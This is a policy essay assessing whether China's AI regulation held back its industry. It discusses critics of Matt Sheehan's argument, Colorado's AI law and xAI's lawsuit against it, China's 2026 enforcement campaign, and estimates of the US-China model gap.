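Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fear that Americans will unintentionally copy part of China's speech control. Their *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, published by R Street in April 2026, addresses American AI laws in general rather than Sheehan's argument. They argue that broad laws push developers to build "more hedged, more lawyered, and more sanitized systems". They would punish people who use AI for fraud, extortion or defamation, but they oppose laws that regulate in advance what AI may say.

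Lukianoff and Thierer's main example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and to produce impact assessments and other documents. They argue that such duties pressure developers to train models around the government's idea of fairness instead of the truth.

The example only partly fits the argument. The law covered AI used for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Rejecting someone's loan application is not obviously speech. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found a more direct threat to speech in the law's exemption for general chatbots. To qualify, a chatbot needed a usage policy that banned "discriminatory or harmful" content, but the law did not define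 "harmful". A cautious company might have banned a lot of lawful speech to be sure of the exemption, much as Chinese companies do when a rule is vague.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. xAI (2026) argued that the law forced developers to conform to "a State-enforced orthodoxy on controversial topics". It objected in particular to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It also brought claims under other parts of the Constitution, including the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the law would pressure companies to adjust their systems according to people's race or sex.

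Three days later, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The parties had asked for the pause together, so it is not evidence of who is right. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

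On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a narrower statute to replace the law. It requires documentation and transparency, and gives consumers new rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new statute drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged, and the privacy group EPIC suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that some or all of the claims may now be moot.

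The state was still holding hearings on draft rules on 26 October. In mid-November the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the constitutional claims. The case therefore shows that a company can use free-speech arguments to delay a broad AI law, but it does not yet show that those arguments are correct.

The dispute over Colorado's draft rules shows that vague powers are a problem in the United States too. The state's attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise was not binding and that the state had not defined the phrase. But American companies can also take such objections to court.

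Narrow laws can also face free-speech challenges. In July 2026 xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. The judge did not settle whether a state may ban the tool itself, as opposed to punishing people who misuse it.

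The free-speech objection therefore applies to part of Sheehan's claim. It is a good reason not to adopt a compulsory test of a chatbot's opinions, even one that replaces socialist values with American ones. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to label commercial products or submit factual filings. Lukianoff and Thierer mainly object to broad regulation, and on that point they are closer to Sheehan than their warnings about China might suggest.

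### The spread of Chinese norms

Other critics worry about China's rules and models spreading abroad. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that information control is a basic design requirement for Chinese AI. Many Chinese models are cheap, and developers anywhere can download and adapt them, but the political restrictions may remain in the adapted versions.

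Wang cites a chatbot for local languages that developers in Uganda built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some companies that offered DeepSeek's model outside China didn't try to remove its political bias, and those that tried did not always succeed.

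Wang also criticises China's proposals for international AI rules, which put state sovereignty first. China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance calls for protecting privacy but does not address freedom of expression or access to information. Countries that adopted this approach could gain new justification for controlling what their citizens read.

Wong and Fedasiuk make a similar argument about safety standards. They say China has so far viewed the safety of AI models "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank has a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas.

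These are strong objections to wholesale imitation, and to using a Chinese benchmark or model without checking its contents. They do not apply to Sheehan's limited claim, because an American law requiring labels or factual filings would not spread Chinese models or political tests. Sheehan also predicted, in his 2023 paper, that Chinese rules would have effects abroad by becoming the "default settings for Chinese technology exports" and influencing, for example, content controls on language models in Indonesia.

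Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write international AI rules instead of leaving that to China. They acknowledge that some Chinese rules address concerns Americans share, such as copyright in training data and child-safe content. *Picking the Rose* argued in 2023 that American criticism of China's rules would be easy to dismiss until the United States wrote better ones.

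## What China's record shows about regulation, protection and innovation

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want anything to get in the way of that lead. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. The next day Sheehan published an essay attacking the belief behind the cancellation, that regulating AI makes a country fall behind. Sheehan wrote that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules.

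Sheehan concedes that the rules at first delayed some companies' chatbots and drove other companies into industrial AI. China's best models were far behind America's when the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and the gap looked likely to widen, but Chinese companies began producing models that could compete with American ones on ability and beat them on efficiency. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 knocked hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares.

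Sheehan's main explanation is that talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. But Sheehan also credits China's approach to making rules, which the government calls *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". The rules were narrow and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Sheehan also thinks the CAC's inexperienced officials learned from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable.

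Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused China to catch up. But if talent and capital matter much more than policy, China might also have caught up under a single clumsy law, so its success is weak evidence that small, flexible rules are better.

### Rules that help the industry

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that the rules were strict in practice. Her 2024 paper, *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Sheehan's *Foreign Policy* essay as an example of the view that China is becoming a leader in AI governance. She argues that China's rules "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly help the industry, though she does not dispute that targeted rules are a sensible method.

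Zhang's explanation starts from the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that a law can change behaviour even if nobody enforces it, because it tells people what the government wants and gives them something to coordinate around. She thinks this matters especially in China, where ministries often contradict one another. A finished regulation is a more credible signal than a speech because rival ministries had to agree on it.

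In early 2023 investors wanted such a signal. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion, and the CAC's April draft suggested AI might be next. When the July measures dropped the harshest demands, investors could infer that the officials who favoured growth had won.

Some courts and local governments have also encouraged the use and development of AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright law protected a picture a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The presiding judge later said that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI for creative work. By 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing power.

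The Chinese state also has a large stake in the industry it regulates. It invests in AI companies through government funds and buys their products, such as facial recognition systems for public security and transport. It also supplies them with data, and government contracts that came with data were pivotal in the rise of China's facial recognition companies. Zhang argues that a government in this position is not strongly committed to strict regulation. American restrictions on chip exports weakened that commitment further, because Beijing did not want to hold its companies back in a contest with the United States.

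Zhang found several signs of leniency. Eleven companies had permission to launch by 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect. Lawyers she interviewed said that from late that year, many companies only had to file their security assessments with a local CAC office instead of obtaining a licence. She wrote that, as of early 2024, nobody had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement.

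The approvals are consistent with Sheehan's account of delays, since the companies approved early included large ones such as Baidu and SenseTime. In January 2024 Baidu's founder said that China had 238 large language models, about 40 of them approved. Many of the others may not have needed approval, because the measures exempt research and services for businesses, but some companies could still have been waiting.

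Zhang and Sheehan partly measure different things. China's rules are strict about political content but much less strict about other harms, which Zhang calls a "bifurcated approach". A company could spend months preparing for the CAC's tests and still face little risk of punishment if its product later harmed a customer.

But "little protective value" is too sweeping. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the first AI rules led platforms to add a switch that turns off recommendations, although many other provisions were too vague to enforce. Chinese workers have also won cases against employers that replaced them with AI. A contributor to ChinaFile describes a man in Hangzhou who supervised quality control for a language model. After an upgrade, his employer offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. A court ruled the dismissal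 illegal and ordered compensation. The ruling shows that Chinese courts do not always favour companies that adopt AI, though this worker relied on employment protections rather than the CAC's rules.

Zhang worries most about delay. Chinese officials answer to their superiors, so they tend to wait for a signal from the top and then act forcefully, sometimes too late. She cites China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market. With AI, the harm could be irreversible by the time senior leaders notice it. The security assessments focus on what a chatbot writes, so a dangerous ability could develop in an exempt research project or industrial system without the CAC examining it.

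This is also a problem for iterative regulation. Officials can fix a bad rule on delivery times a year later and couriers will be better off, but fixing a rule after somebody has used a model to start an epidemic would be too late to prevent it. Targeted rules therefore suit harms that show up early and on a small scale, as most of the harms China has regulated so far do.

Zhang (2023) also warned in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that leniency could eventually hurt the industry, because shielding large companies from accountability could entrench their dominance and stifle innovation.

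Emmie Hine, a doctoral researcher in law and technology, made a related argument for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. She describes the enforcement of China's rules as "spotty" and the rules themselves as reactive, because each followed an embarrassment such as the exposé on couriers or the launch of ChatGPT. In her account, the party lets companies innovate as long as they do not threaten its control, and keeps the rules as a "hammer" in case they do. She cites as a precedent China's 2008 antitrust law, which she says the government did not enforce until 2020, when it used the law against technology companies. Zhang makes the more moderate claim that regulators had acted against these companies before 2020, but too leniently to deter them.

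Calling China's rules reactive is a weak criticism, since Sheehan recommends waiting until a problem comes into focus. A more serious criticism is that officials keep rules in reserve, leaving them unenforced until they choose to use them. Companies cannot tell from the text of a rule what officials will tolerate, and the public may get the protection the rule promises only when the Communist Party has some other reason to act.

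### When Beijing loosens its controls

Singer and Sheehan offer a reason for the leniency that Zhang observed. They argue that Beijing tightens its control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The economy matters too, because a crackdown's economic damage is easier to absorb when growth is high.

Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated other technology companies and wrote its first two AI rules.

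Then ChatGPT appeared, a month after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. China's economy grew only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. The CAC softened its draft on generative AI, and the economic planning agency became the second signatory of the final version. Beijing also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan add that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot's unacceptable answer about Taiwan is read by one person, while a post can reach millions.

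The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Officials may have become more lenient, or companies may have become better at passing the CAC's audits of how chatbots answered politically sensitive questions. Sheehan's view that regulators had learned their job would also explain the increase, and the totals alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

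The paper makes Sheehan's 2026 essay less persuasive. China did much of its catching up between late 2022 and early 2025, a period Singer and Sheehan describe as one of relative loosening. They still call the requirements "highly burdensome", so this was hardly deregulation. But China's leaders seem to have eased the rules partly because they feared strict ones would hold the country back, the same fear Trump expressed.

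Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Officials in the company's home province were reportedly screening its investors, and some employees had surrendered their passports. New labelling rules were also coming. But the economy was still weak, and venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. For the first time since 2017, technological confidence gave Beijing a reason to tighten control while weak growth gave it a reason to loosen it. Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would have more influence on policy.

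### Enforcement in 2026

China has since enforced its AI rules more actively. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against companies that had failed to register their models, test them properly or label their output. The CAC removed more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, including websites, apps and AI agents, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site. It also closed more than 26,000 accounts and took down nine illegal open-source datasets.

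The second phase focused on misuse of AI, such as false information, impersonation and material harmful to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by early September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC said that the companies behind China's main chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output. It also said that enforcement differed by region. Beijing made platforms improve their filters, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves and published explanations of AI's risks.

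All these figures come from the regulator. They show a lot of activity but not how many products broke the rules, so nobody can calculate how likely an offender was to get caught. The totals for deleted material do not separate fraud from political speech, so they are a poor measure of how well the campaign protected the public.

Ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026 give a better idea of the penalties. Two were about generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that wrote text and made images. The program had no visible or hidden labels, and the company had not carried out the required security assessment. Officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline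 those responsible.

Officials fined neither AI company, but they fined the organisations in six of the other eight cases, which concerned matters such as hacked websites and leaked data. One likely reason is that the 2023 measures contain no fine of their own. Being taken offline is still a severe penalty for a small company, and *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) advised businesses to pay particular attention to both AI cases. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that the CAC had also sanctioned two apps from a larger company, ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules.

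Zhang's observation that no AI company had been held to account is therefore out of date for enforcement in general. Officials now punish companies for missing labels, and labels help people recognise fakes. But both September cases concerned duties owed to the regulator or to viewers at large, and neither company had to compensate anyone.

Hine's description holds up better. Enforcement by campaign is uneven almost by definition, and Zhang explains that Beijing uses campaigns to push a slow bureaucracy into action. The timing also fits Singer and Sheehan's theory, since Beijing became stricter after its companies had caught up. But the timing is only weak evidence for the theory, because the CAC runs a similar clean-up campaign every year and would probably have taken some action anyway.

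### The gap with the United States

In June 2023, many American experts thought China would stay well behind the United States in AI. Helen Toner of CSET and her colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of China overtaking a regulated American industry were overblown. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind, and Chinese companies relied heavily on American research and chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

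Toner and her colleagues had also warned that China's rules could become a real obstacle to its companies. But they were writing about the strict April draft, which the CAC softened a month after their warning, so DeepSeek's success does not show what would have happened under that draft.

The 2023 essay and Sheehan's 2026 essay reached similar conclusions from nearly opposite facts. The first argued that America could safely regulate AI because China was far behind, while Sheehan argued that it could do so because China had caught up under heavier rules. Both arguments may be sound, but the contrast suggests that the case for American regulation depends less on China's progress than either essay implies.

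By late 2026 the gap between publicly available US and Chinese models was small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* measures the gap in time and reports that it has shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly 2–3 months.

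These figures probably make China look closer than it is. In July the Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its new model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best available American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said it was probably China's most capable model but disputed the claim of parity, citing a joint American and British government assessment. Rankings of public models also leave out systems that American companies have not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

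Sheehan himself wrote in June that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the past year, and a ChinaFile contributor thought the gap was widening. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. "Largely caught up" is a fair description of the models that anyone can use, but perhaps not of the most powerful ones.

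### What the comparison can prove

China's record refutes the claim that a country with strict AI rules cannot compete. But nobody knows how fast China would have moved without those rules, so they may still have slowed it considerably. Without them, Chinese companies might have caught up in 2024 instead of 2025, or China might have produced several more companies as good as DeepSeek.

The gap between the two countries' best models is also a poor measure of the burden of regulation. That burden falls more heavily on small companies, because large ones can afford lawyers and testers, and a start-up that abandons its chatbot drops out of the comparison. This is true of the companies Sheehan describes that switched to industrial AI, though they may have built something useful there. Zhang reports that licensing and the weak economy led many Chinese start-ups to look for customers abroad.

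The comparison may understate how well China can innovate under regulation, because American export controls limit its access to chips. Its models might be better without these limits, and an observer who ignored them could blame regulation for a delay that the chip shortage caused. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes Chinese companies as having to cope with both regulation and the chip shortage. According to Singer and Sheehan, though, the controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls.

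Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, has the opposite effect. It lets a company copy some of a rival's abilities without repeating all the research. If Chinese companies gained a lot this way, they could keep up despite costly rules at home because American companies were doing the expensive research. The ChinaFile contributor who sees the gap widening says that Chinese laboratories depend partly on American models. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, disputes that distillation is the main explanation for their performance, noting that American companies' own figures show minimal access by developers such as DeepSeek. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even a small one makes China's experience less relevant to a country whose companies are in the lead and have nobody to copy.

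China's information controls also helped the companies they burdened. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and China has long kept foreign rivals largely out of its internet. A Chinese company that waited months for approval therefore did not lose its customers to OpenAI. An American company waiting for approval would have no such protection from American competitors that were approved faster, or from foreign ones that the rule did not cover.

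Sheehan's best reply is that American proposals are far lighter than China's rules. If Chinese companies could catch up while putting thousands of questions to their chatbots and vetting their training data, American companies should survive a voluntary 30-day test. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the burden, and it helps that China's rules mostly delay product releases and leave research alone. But the two countries test for different things. Singer told The New York Times that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection, while California requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control. A test for such dangers might take longer than a test of political answers, or force a company to make deeper changes to its model.

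The argument also depends on how strictly China enforced its rules while its companies were catching up. The CAC made companies test their chatbots and control what the chatbots wrote about politics, so the record is decent evidence that an AI industry can withstand such requirements. It enforced companies' duties to customers and workers much less, at least until 2026, so the earlier years provide little evidence of how proper enforcement would affect the industry. The 2026 campaign may eventually provide better evidence, but it has run for only eight months, and most of the products it removed were websites, apps and agents rather than the leading models on which the two countries compete.
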